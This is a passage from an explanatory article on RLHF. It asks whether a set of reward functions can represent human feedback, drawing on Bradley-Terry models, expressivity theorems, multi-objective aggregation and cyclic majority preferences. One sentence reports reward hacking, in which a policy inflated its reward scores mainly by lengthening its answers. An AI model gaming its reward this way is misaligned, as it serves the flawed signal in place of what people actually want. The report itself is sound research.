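# Whether a collection of separate reward functions can represent human feedback in reinforcement learning

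## What would it mean for reward functions to represent human feedback?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a chatbot, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In a board game, the reward is easy to define, such as one for a win and zero for a loss. Most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg or a helpful answer, but nobody knows how to write down a reward for either. The usual remedy is to ask people to judge examples of the agent's behaviour and to fit a reward function to their judgments. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

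RLHF normally produces one reward function. But people judge by several standards at once, disagree with one another, and change their minds, so some researchers have proposed using several reward functions instead. Whether such a set can represent the feedback depends on what "represent" means. The word has at least three meanings here, and in practice a set can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

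### Rewards, returns and policies

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of coffee to a desk. At each moment the robot is in some state (where it stands, whether it still holds the cup) and takes an action, such as a step to the left. Its policy is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. It might give 10 for the step that brings the coffee to the desk and 0 for every other step. Researchers call such a reward Markov because it depends only on the present state and action, not on what came before.

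The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards usually discounted. If γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, then

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can take two routes. The short route crosses a white rug and takes two steps, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The long route goes round the rug in four steps and returns 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. An agent trained on this reward function will learn to walk over the rug. If the designer adds a penalty of 3 for the step onto the rug, the short route returns −3 + 9 = 6 and the agent will learn to go round. With a penalty of 1, the short route would return 8 and the agent would still cross the rug. Because the designer specifies rewards and not a route, a modest error in the rewards is enough to make the agent learn the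 wrong policy.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

RLHF replaces the designer's guess about the rug with human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the procedure into three steps: collecting feedback, learning a reward function from it (the reward model), and optimising the policy against that model.

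Most later work follows the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. One neural network learned a reward function that predicted their choices, while another learned to earn that reward. As the agent improved, the contractors compared new clips of its behaviour. Most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks in the study took five hours of human time or less, with feedback on under 1% of the agent's interactions. With about an hour of comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand.

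The link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Let y and y′ be two clips, or two responses to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers y is

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. If the reward model assigns a reward of 2 to the long route and 1 to the short route, the difference is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the model predicts that people will choose the long route about 73% of the time. Equal rewards would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%. A training algorithm fits the model by adjusting the rewards to reduce the total loss. The loss for each choice people made is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice, so it is 0.31 when somebody picks the long route and 1.31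 when somebody picks the short one.

Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 50 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. The formula also doesn't distinguish one person who picks the long route 73 times in 100 from a population in which 73 people in 100 always pick it, because both produce the same data and the same reward function. When contractors marked two clips as equally good, Christiano and colleagues split the label evenly between the clips, but when contractors said they could not compare them, the researchers left the comparison out of the data.

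The set-up is simpler in one respect for language models. In *Lecture 2* of a course on the method, Lambert notes that there is no environment to move through. The prompts come from a dataset, the reward model scores the whole response at once, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

### One number or several

The practice of fitting one reward function rests on the reward hypothesis, which Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit to the computer scientists Richard Sutton (2004) and Michael Littman (2017). It says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. If that is right, one reward function is enough in principle, and the only difficulty is finding it. The hypothesis is disputed. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling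 the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions a person's preferences must meet for it to hold, while Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, proved that some classes of task cannot be expressed by any single Markov reward.

The practical case for several reward functions does not depend on how that dispute is resolved. Even if one number is enough in principle, somebody has to combine many considerations into it, and in Lambert's account a model of preferences at best compresses a landscape with many dimensions into one. A single score for the coffee run does not show whether the robot lost marks for slowness or for the rug, or who deducted them. Separate functions keep that information. Here, a reward collection is a set of separate reward functions, and aggregation is whatever rule turns them into one training signal or one ranking of policies. Researchers have wanted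 a collection for four different reasons.

The household may have several objectives, such as getting its coffee quickly and keeping its rug clean. Silver, Sutton and two co-authors argued in 2021 that a single reward can encode a weighted mix of such aims. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted sums cannot reach every sensible compromise, and that an agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt quickly when the trade-off changes. For example, if the household replaces its white rug with a brown one, a robot with separate rewards for speed and cleanliness needs only a new weight.

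Human feedback may come from several people, who may disagree. Casper and colleagues cite three RLHF projects that reported agreement rates of between 63% and 77% among annotators, or between annotators and researchers. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 51% of users prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. A system that cannot tell users apart can either always give the majority's answer, which disappoints 49% of users every time, or mix the answers in proportion, which disappoints everyone about half the time. A system with a reward function for each user could give everyone the answer they prefer.

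There may be several kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds, including ratings, comparisons and demonstrations, trained a separate reward model on each, and combined the models in an ensemble. Having several kinds of feedback is the weakest of the four reasons for keeping the functions apart, since all six models estimate the same underlying reward. *MAVRL* (2026) instead combines evidence from all kinds of feedback into one shared estimate, using a different probability model for each kind.

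Finally, there may be only one right reward function, but we may not know which it is. Casper and colleagues note that many reward functions can fit the same feedback even with unlimited data. If every rug in the clips lies in the living room, penalizing rugs explains people's choices as well as penalizing the living room does. Christiano and colleagues had already trained an ensemble of reward predictors on random resamples of the comparisons and averaged their outputs. They also used disagreement among the predictors to decide which clips to show people next, but they described this method as crude and found that it made performance worse on some tasks.

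These reasons matter because they call for different treatment when two functions in the collection disagree. If the functions are competing estimates of one reward, disagreement reflects uncertainty about that reward, and it is reasonable to average them or collect more data. Disagreement between functions that represent different people's rewards may be accurate, in which case more data will only confirm it. Averaging those functions is like assuming a single user who holds the average preference, as Barreto and colleagues observe of ordinary RLHF. Published work uses the word "ensemble" for both cases, but a method that suits one can do harm in the other.

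### Three tests

A reward collection could represent human feedback in any of three senses, and each suggests a test.

The judgment test is whether the collection reproduces people's stated judgments. Researchers usually measure this by accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks the same way people did. For a collection, someone must also specify which function represents which person or standard.

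A collection passes the behaviour test if the policy that ranks highest under the collection and its aggregation rule behaves the way people want. That policy may do things that appear in none of the comparisons.

The training test is whether an agent trained on the collection performs as well as one trained on the feedback itself. A direct comparison is rarely practical, because a person would have to score behaviour throughout hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues therefore used tasks with a known reward, hid it from the agent, and checked whether learning from comparisons worked nearly as well as learning from that reward. On some tasks human feedback worked better, possibly because people's choices gave the agent more guidance during training.

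The coffee robot shows how a collection can pass one test and fail another. Ana cares only about speed, and her reward function is the original one, under which the short route returns 9 and the long route 7.29. Ben's includes the penalty of 3, so for him the short route returns 6 and the long route still returns 7.29. Together the two functions correctly predict which route each person prefers, so the collection passes the judgment test. But the robot has one cup to carry and must take one route. With equal weights, the short route averages 7.5, which is higher than the long route's 7.29. If Ben gets 60% of the weight, the short route averages 7.2, which is lower. Ana's and Ben's comparisons don't determine the weights, and without them the collection does not single out a behaviour. Conversely, a reward of 1 for a perfect delivery and 0 for everything else identifies the best policy but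 cannot predict whether people would rather have their coffee late or spilled.

A single reward function can fail the training test even when it ranks everything correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models in turn. The scores of another, high-quality reward model stood in for the true human reward. One of the reward models used for training was this true reward with the gaps between responses shrunk but their order preserved, so it agreed with the true reward on 100% of pairs. The others, which had learned from comparisons in the usual way, agreed on only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses. Training on the perfectly accurate model nevertheless raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate ones.

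This happens because the algorithm samples responses and makes the better-scoring ones more likely, by an amount that depends on the gaps between scores. If the language model's likely responses score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, their order is right but each update barely changes the model. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the spread of scores over the responses the current model tends to give. On a common scale, it was 0.11 for the squeezed reward and between 0.31 and 0.63 for the learned reward models. The researchers also proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, however accurate the ranking.

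This result is about speed. Accuracy still matters, because in longer runs the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner, and the true reward could start to fall. Razin and colleagues also show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The same reward function can therefore succeed or fail depending on how it is used and which language model it trains, since the variance depends on both the function and the language model.

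Evidence from larger systems is similar but less clear. In *R-Align* (2026), a study of reward models that write out their reasoning, accuracy on one benchmark correlated only weakly with the quality of the language models trained on them (r = 0.366). The correlation was 0.947 for a score that also took account of the reasoning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that benchmark scores are generally a useful guide but can miss reward hacking, where a policy exploits flaws in its reward. In that study, training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores largely by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

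The choice of comparisons seems to matter a good deal. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies on 17 reward models and found that accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than a tenth of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the study's own benchmark explained more than 60%. So a well-chosen judgment test can predict the outcome of training. Such a test has been harder to find for individual users, the case closest to a collection with one function per person. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared rankings of reward models with the results of reinforcement learning. Two existing benchmarks adapted to personal preferences had rank correlations of 0.03 and 0.14 with those results, and the new benchmark built for the purpose had a correlation of 0.37.

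## What can several reward functions express that one cannot?

Even if people could say exactly which policies they accept, a single Markov reward could not pick out some sets of acceptable policies. Two or more reward functions can pick out some of the sets it misses. This concerns the behaviour test, in which a collection has to rank the right policies highest. Most of the extra power comes from the rule that combines the functions rather than from how many there are.

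### A task that defeats a single reward

Abel and colleagues describe an environment with two states and two actions, in which the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. For example, a robot might move back and forth between a kitchen and a study, and in each room it can either charge its battery or keep working. The household wants it to charge in exactly one of the rooms and doesn't mind which, because charging in both wastes electricity and charging in neither lets the battery run out.

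The robot has four deterministic policies, meaning policies that always choose the same action in the same state. It can charge in neither room, in the kitchen only, in the study only, or in both. If it starts in the kitchen and the discount factor is 0.9, its kitchen visits have a discounted total of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 5.26, and its study visits have a total of 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 4.74. Under any Markov reward,

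return = 5.26 × (reward for its action in the kitchen) + 4.74 × (reward for its action in the study).

The returns of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as those of the two unacceptable policies, whatever the rewards are, because both sums include the same rewards for charging and for working in each room. If a reward function makes both acceptable policies optimal, each earns the highest possible return, M, so the unacceptable policies also earn 2M between them. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M and is also optimal.

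Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may earn different returns as long as each earns more than every unacceptable policy. This lets a single reward function express some tasks that it otherwise could not. If the household ruled out only the policy of charging in both rooms, a reward of 1 for working and 0 for charging would give that policy a return of 0 and the other three returns of 4.74, 5.26 and 10. A single reward function still cannot express the original task, because the returns of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as those of the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both be higher.

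Abel and colleagues also found such failures in randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies. They drew 200 sets for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting had some sets that no Markov reward could express, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. A single reward function is therefore least likely to capture the preferences of people who would accept several quite different ways of doing a job.

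### Two rewards and two thresholds

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves the two-state task with two reward functions and a minimum return for each. Charging earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second, and working earns 0 under both. A policy is acceptable if its return is at least 2 under the first function and at least −8 under the second. For the household, one function tracks charging and the other tracks the electricity bill.

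| Where the robot charges | Charging return (minimum 2) | Electricity return (minimum −8) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither room | 0 | 0 | Too little charging |
| Study only | 4.74 | −4.74 | Acceptable |
| Kitchen only | 5.26 | −5.26 | Acceptable |
| Both rooms | 10 | −10 | Too much electricity |

The electricity function is the charging function with its sign reversed, so it adds no information. Summing the two gives every policy a return of 0. A single function could express the same task if its return had to be at least 2 and at most 8, so the thresholds make the task expressible.

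Miura's general result uses discounted state-action visitation, which is the expected number of times a policy takes a given action in a given state, with later visits discounted. The policy that charges only in the kitchen has a visitation of 5.26 for charging in the kitchen, 4.74 for working in the study, and 0 for the other two pairs. These four numbers are the policy's coordinates in a four-dimensional space. A policy's return is the sum of its visitations, each multiplied by the matching reward, so the policies that meet a minimum return under one reward function are the points on one side of a flat boundary. Several such boundaries enclose a region with flat sides.

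A region of this kind is convex, meaning that if it contains two points, it contains every point between them. It must therefore contain the convex hull of the acceptable policies, which is the set of all weighted averages of their points. An unacceptable policy inside that hull will pass however many thresholds the designer adds. If no unacceptable policy lies inside the hull, thresholds can exclude every unacceptable policy and keep every acceptable one, because a flat boundary can cut off any single point outside the hull. This requires at most one reward function for each unacceptable policy.

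A single reward function with a single threshold must put all the acceptable policies on one side of a boundary and all the unacceptable ones on the other. Miura shows that this is possible exactly when the convex hulls of the two groups do not touch. The robot's four policies form the corners of a rectangle, with the acceptable ones at opposite corners. The two hulls are the rectangle's diagonals, which cross, so one reward function cannot separate the groups. Two reward functions, each with its own threshold, can separate them because neither unacceptable policy lies on the diagonal between the acceptable ones.

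The condition always holds for deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy has the same visitation as an unacceptable one. Two policies that differ only in a state the robot never reaches have the same visitation, so no collection of Markov rewards can tell them apart. The condition can fail for randomised policies. Suppose the robot tosses a coin in each room to decide whether to charge. Its returns are 5 and −5, so it meets both of Miura's thresholds, although it will often charge in both rooms in a row or in neither. Its visitation is exactly halfway between those of the two acceptable policies, so it meets every set of thresholds that they both meet.

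The bound on the number of functions is little help in a large problem. An environment with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, or about a million. If people accept ten of them, the bound is roughly a million reward functions, and constructing them requires a list of the unacceptable policies, which people who compare clips or responses never produce. One threshold may exclude thousands of policies at once, so a small collection may be enough, but Miura gives no algorithm for finding one or checking whether one exists.

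Some tasks that seem to need several reward functions need only one if the state includes a memory of past actions. Bowling and colleagues point to follow-up work in which Abel and others resolved the two-state task this way. If the state includes what the robot did in the previous room, one Markov reward is enough: 1 for charging after working, 1 for working after charging, and 0 otherwise. This reward even ranks the coin-tosser below the acceptable policies.

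### When several rewards collapse into one

Thresholds are only one way to combine reward functions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider every rule that ranks policies using their expected return under each function. They ask when a collection can be scalarised, meaning replaced by one Markov reward that gives the same ranking in the same environment with the same discount factor. They prove that if any such reward exists, some weighted sum of the original functions also gives that ranking. A collection therefore expresses a ranking that a single Markov reward cannot exactly when no weighted sum of its functions gives the same ranking.

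The proof uses the fact that the rule depends only on the returns. Two policies with equal returns under every function must tie, so the replacement reward must also give them equal returns. Returns are linear in visitation, and if one linear quantity cannot change while several others stay fixed, it must be a weighted sum of the others.

This closely resembles a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each member of a group, and the group as a whole, ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate needed a new proof because Harsanyi also assumed a finite set of outcomes and allowed every lottery over them, whereas an agent may have infinitely many possible histories, and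 its policies can produce only some of the lotteries. In both settings, someone who wants a single function for Ana and Ben can choose only the weights.

Skalse and Abate applied the theorem to four rules that people might prefer to a weighted sum. Except in special cases, none of these rules can be expressed as a single Markov reward.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When one Markov reward gives the same ranking |
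|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the most important function, with the next one used only to break ties | Only if the functions that distinguish policies at all put them in the same order or in exactly opposite orders |
| Worst case | By the lowest return under any function | Only if one function gives the lowest return for every policy |
| Threshold counting | By the number of minimum returns they meet | Only if every policy meets the same minimums |
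| Constrained | By one function, among policies that meet a minimum under another | Only if both functions give the same ranking, or the minimum makes no difference |

The coffee household is one of the special cases. Ben's reward function is Ana's with a penalty for the rug, so his return is never higher than hers, and ranking policies by the worse-off person's return is the same as ranking them by Ben's. If Ben also benefited from something Ana did not, such as a quieter robot, each of them could be the worse-off person under some policies, and no single Markov reward would give the worst-case ranking.

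These results depend on requiring the reward to reproduce the whole ranking of policies. If people only want one deterministic policy to come out best, a single Markov reward is always enough, for example one giving 1 for each action that policy would take and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate require more because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also put the mediocre ones in the right order. This requirement seems reasonable. Nobody has established how much people lose in practice when a weighted sum replaces the rule they want, and Skalse and Abate leave this as an open problem.

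Even a plain sum of reward functions can express something a single Markov reward cannot if the functions discount the future differently. Pitis (2023) studies this case in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Suppose that every hour the robot can do a job worth 1 to Ana or a job worth 1.5 to Ben, and that Ana's discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5. In the first hour, Ben's job adds 1.5 to the sum of their returns and Ana's adds 1. In the second hour, Ben's job adds 0.75 and Ana's adds 0.9, and Ana's job stays ahead from then on. The best plan is therefore to serve Ben in the first hour and Ana in every later hour, although the robot's situation is the same every hour. A Markov reward always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and such a policy cannot follow this plan.

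### Combining returns before or after averaging

Suppose a household wants its robot to avoid bad extremes, and the robot has three routes. The fast one scores 10 for speed and 0 for cleanliness, the clean one scores 0 and 10, and a middle one scores 4 and 4. No weighted sum ever picks the middle route, because for any weights that add up to 1, it scores 4 and one of the other routes scores at least 5. Vamplew and colleagues had this kind of compromise in mind when they argued that weighted sums are too restrictive.

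A robot that tosses a coin each morning between the fast route and the clean one averages 5 for speed and 5 for cleanliness, which beats the middle route on both. Whether this is an improvement depends on when the scores are combined. If the household takes the lower score each day and then averages over days, this robot gets 0 and the middle route gets 4. If it averages each score first and then takes the lower, the robot gets 5. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, call the first quantity the expected scalarised return and the second the scalarised expected return. The first suits someone who needs every delivery to be tolerable, and the second suits someone who cares about totals over a month.

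*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) includes this distinction in a comparison of 17 ways to specify an objective. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The paper compares all 289 ordered pairs. Three of the 17 formalisms use several rewards, and how expressive they are depends heavily on where the combining function is applied.

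"Inner" multi-objective reinforcement learning applies the combining function to the returns of each run and then averages the results. Extra reward functions add no expressive power here if the combining function can be any function. A single reward function can be chosen so that every possible run has a different return, and the combining function can then map each return to any desired score. However, nobody could write such a function for a real task, and several meaningful rewards may be far easier to specify.

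"Outer" multi-objective reinforcement learning averages each return and then combines the averages. It can produce every ranking that the inner version can, and more. For example, people may want an outcome to happen in at least half of all runs but not care how much more often it happens. No score for individual runs can express this, because a score that favours the outcome always favours making it more frequent. Miura's thresholds are also an example of the outer version. To express everything it can, the outer version needs one reward function for every combination of a state, an action and a next state, which makes 400 functions for ten states and four actions. This is far fewer than a million, but only because the combining function can be arbitrarily complicated.

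The third version, "generalised outer", drops the requirement that the result be a number and allows any ranking of the vectors of average returns, including lexicographic rankings that no numerical score can reproduce. Subramani and colleagues suspect that there is no efficient way to optimise the most expressive formalisms in general. Their comparison covers only policies that depend on the current state, not on memory.

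### Risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate examine two further classes of task that a single Markov reward function mostly cannot express. A shortage of reward functions is not the main problem in either class.

The first is caution about risk. People may prefer a policy that reliably returns 5 to one that returns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, although the gamble has the higher average, 5.5. Economists usually model such caution with a curve that flattens as the total grows. With square roots, the safe policy scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no new Markov reward can have the square root of the old return as its return when the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is. If two Markov rewards put all conceivable histories in the same order, the return of one is the return of the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, and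 a square root does not have this form.

Adding more functions to a weighted sum doesn't help here, because a weighted sum of Markov rewards is itself a Markov reward. Applying the curve to the total reward from each run solves the problem, and this requires only one reward function. The agent must then track how much reward it has collected, because a gamble may be worth taking only when it is ahead.

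The need to keep count creates a practical problem, which also affects agents with several rewards and a non-linear combining function. An ordinary agent can stop receiving rewards when training ends, because its policy depends only on the state. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an agent whose choices depend on the rewards it has already accrued must keep receiving them. If those rewards come from models of human feedback, the models have to keep running for as long as the agent is in use.

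The other class is what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. No single reward function expresses this in all environments, although a designer who knows an environment completely can write an ordinary reward function for it that penalises every state from which the agent cannot return.

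Adding more Markov rewards to the collection would not help if the household robot's task is to keep a way out. Suppose the robot can spend the night in the cellar or the pantry, and one of the two doors locks behind it. The robot never tries the door before morning, so for a given choice of room, its states and actions are the same whichever door locks. Every Markov reward, and so every collection of them, therefore gives that choice the same return in both cases. But to keep a way out, the robot must choose the room whose door does not lock, which differs between the two cases. To express this task, the designer needs a reward that takes a model of the environment as an input.

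### The case for a single reward

Bowling and colleagues approach the matter from the other side and ask what people's preferences must be like for one reward to suffice. They start with preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is the full sequence of observations and actions. Four of their five axioms come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: people can compare any two lotteries, even if the answer is that they are indifferent.
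- Transitivity: if they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when a coin toss replaces each of them, with the same chance, by the same third option C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

If preferences meet these four axioms, each history can be given a number such that people prefer the lottery with the higher average number. A designer could turn these numbers into a reward by giving the agent, at each step, the change in the number, but that reward might depend on the whole history. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. It requires that putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a discount factor that depends only on that step. Adding a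 shared past can shrink or erase a preference but cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that, if the discount factor may vary from step to step, preferences meet all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward represents them.

The charging robot's household breaks the fifth axiom. It wants the robot to charge in the study if it has just worked in the kitchen, and to work in the study if it has just charged, so changing the shared first step reverses the preference. This is why a little memory was enough to fix that task.

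Constraints on average returns are a more serious problem, because they break two of the first four axioms. Suppose the household wants as much speed as possible, provided average cleanliness is at least 0. Plan A scores 1 for speed and 0 for cleanliness, and plan B scores 4 and −2. The household prefers A, because B breaks the constraint. Now add plan C, which scores 0 for speed and 2 for cleanliness, and suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to choose either between A and C or between B and C. The mixture of A and C averages 0.5 for speed and 1 for cleanliness, and the mixture of B and C averages 2 and 0. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, so the household now prefers the one with B because it is faster, which violates independence.

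Continuity also fails. A plan D that scores 3 for speed and 0 for cleanliness is better than A, which is better than B. If the robot chooses randomly between D and B, any chance of B brings average cleanliness below 0 and makes the mixture worse than A. Following D for certain is better than A, so no mixture of D and B is exactly as good as A.

A defender of single rewards can conclude that such constraints are not coherent goals, but that is harder to accept when the constraint resembles a budget. If the household can afford a certain amount of cleaning each month, a clean day leaves more of that budget for a dirty one, and the reversal looks sensible. Subramani and colleagues also ask whether goals that violate the axioms are unreasonable, but they do not settle the question.

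Silver, Sutton and their co-authors, whose 2021 paper prompted the reply from Vamplew and colleagues, were more confident that a scalar reward is enough. They wrote that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They regarded multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases that a solution to the general problem would also cover. Vamplew and colleagues replied that methods for vectors are the general ones, because a scalar reward is a vector with one entry. The disagreement dates back to at least 2015, when, according to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, Sutton told them after a talk that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

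The theorems settle part of this dispute. If the single reward must be Markov, the weighted combinations are the only items on the 2021 list that it can always express. If it may depend on the whole history, it can also represent risk aversion and differences in discounting, which makes the 2021 paper right about far more. Neither kind of reward can represent a ranking that breaks independence or continuity, such as a lexicographic ranking or a constraint on averages.

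Vamplew and colleagues also note that evolution selects for reproductive success alone, yet animals have separate drives such as hunger and thirst. Parts of the brain may compare these drives on a common scale, but the weight of each drive changes with the animal's condition. This is weak evidence that several rewards can express more than one, because a single reward can also change the weights as long as the state records how hungry the animal is. Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent trained on a single reward might develop several internal objectives, but they argue that designers would do better to build these in than to hope they emerge.

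Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argue that separate rewards also have a practical advantage in learning. If a designer builds a threshold into a single reward computed outside the agent, the designer cannot give any reward until the run ends, because an agent that has reached the threshold may fall below it again. The agent then has little to learn from during the run, whereas an agent that receives each reward separately gets feedback at every step. They accept that methods for several rewards usually need more computation.

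Any agent that chooses between actions has to compare them, so some function S must turn its vector of values V into a single number. As far as choosing goes, the agent then has one objective, S(V), and calling it multi-objective is a matter of taste. But S(V) need not be the return of any Markov reward, and it usually isn't when S is a threshold or a minimum, so an ordinary single-reward algorithm may have no suitable reward to maximise.

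When S is a plain sum, a single reward function can produce the same behaviour, so the only advantage of separate functions is that they are easier to inspect and reweight. An agent can keep this advantage by predicting the return from each function separately and adding the predictions only when it chooses an action. After the weights change, though, habits the agent has already learned may take longer to fade.

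The objection is strongest for language models whose reward model scores a whole response at once. If S takes the lower of an accuracy score and a politeness score for each response, the result is itself an ordinary reward function, so the two functions express nothing that one could not. They can still express more when people care about rates across many responses, such as a limit of one refusal in 20 harmless requests, because no single response can show whether the model has stayed within the limit.

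## Can a set of reward functions reproduce people's disagreements and inconsistent choices?

A weighted collection of reward functions can reproduce many disagreements that a single reward function cannot, including cases where most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. It cannot reproduce one person who always chooses in that circular pattern, or people who become more likely to choose a response because a worse one appears beside it. These limits apply to the judgment test, in which the collection only has to predict people's choices, without anyone deciding what the agent should do about them.

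Each reward function is used only to rank the possible responses to a prompt. Its weight is the share of people, or of one person's choices on different occasions, that it represents. The predicted share of choices that favour response A over response B is the total weight of the functions that give A the higher reward.

### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose Ana, Ben and a third housemate, Cleo, ask a chatbot how to get coffee out of a rug and receive three responses, A, B and C. From best to worst, Ana ranks them ABC, Ben BCA and Cleo CAB. Two-thirds of the housemates therefore prefer A to B (Ana and Cleo), B to C (Ana and Ben) and C to A (Ben and Cleo). Three equally weighted reward functions, one per person, reproduce all three majorities. A single reward function cannot, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices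 gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts an even split on every pair.

This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a single reward function can rank every pair of responses as the majority does if and only if the majority preferences contain no such cycle.

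A single reward function can also contradict the majority when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses BAC, from best to worst, and 40% rank them ACB. A majority then prefers B to each of the others. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that a Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data ranks responses by Borda score, which is the share of people who prefer a response to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. B scores 60%, because 60% prefer it to A and 60% to C. A scores 70%, because 40% prefer it to B and everyone prefers it to C. The model therefore gives A the highest reward, although it would favour B if C were left out. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), adding a third option similarly moved nearly all of the trained policy's probability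 from the majority's favourite to its rival. Two reward functions, one for each ranking, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, reproduce every share in the 60/40 example exactly.

### How far a weighted set of rankings can go

A collection can produce cycles only up to a certain strength. No ranking satisfies all three of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so each function in a collection satisfies at most two, and the three predicted shares add up to at most 2. The housemates reach this limit, with three shares of two thirds. Shares of 70% each would add up to 2.1, and those of a person who always chose A over B, B over C and C over A would add up to 3. No collection can reproduce either pattern, however many functions it has and however they are weighted.

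Adding noise to the rewards doesn't raise the limit. The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to adding an independent random amount to each reward before comparing them. Each draw of those random amounts produces an ordinary ranking, so a noisy reward function is already a weighted set of rankings.

The same kind of counting gives the answer in every other case. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter published the general condition in 1991, and *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) contains a short proof. For any list of choices, with repeats allowed, the shares of people who make each choice must add up to no more than the largest number of choices on the list that one ranking can agree with. If this holds for every list, some weighted set of rankings produces the shares.

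The limit on the strength of majorities does not restrict which response wins each pair. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that people with consistent rankings can produce any pattern of majorities. The construction uses two rankings for each pair of responses. If A has to beat B, one ranking puts A first, B second and the rest after them in some order. The other puts the rest first in the reverse order, followed by A and then B. The two rankings agree that A beats B and cancel out on every other pair. With ten responses this takes 90 rankings, and each majority wins by only 46 to 44.

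According to *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026), Stearns showed in 1959 that n + 2 rankings are enough for n responses, down from n(n − 1). For ten responses, that means 12 rankings instead of 90. In 1964, Erdős and Moser completed the proof that the number needed grows in proportion to n / log n. Any fixed number of equally weighted functions is therefore too small to produce every pattern of majorities once there are enough responses. Three functions can produce every pattern among seven responses but not among eight. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, show that five are enough for 12 responses but not for 22. In the patterns they found that five functions cannot produce, each response beats about half of the others, and human preferences may rarely look like that.

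### When a third option changes the choice

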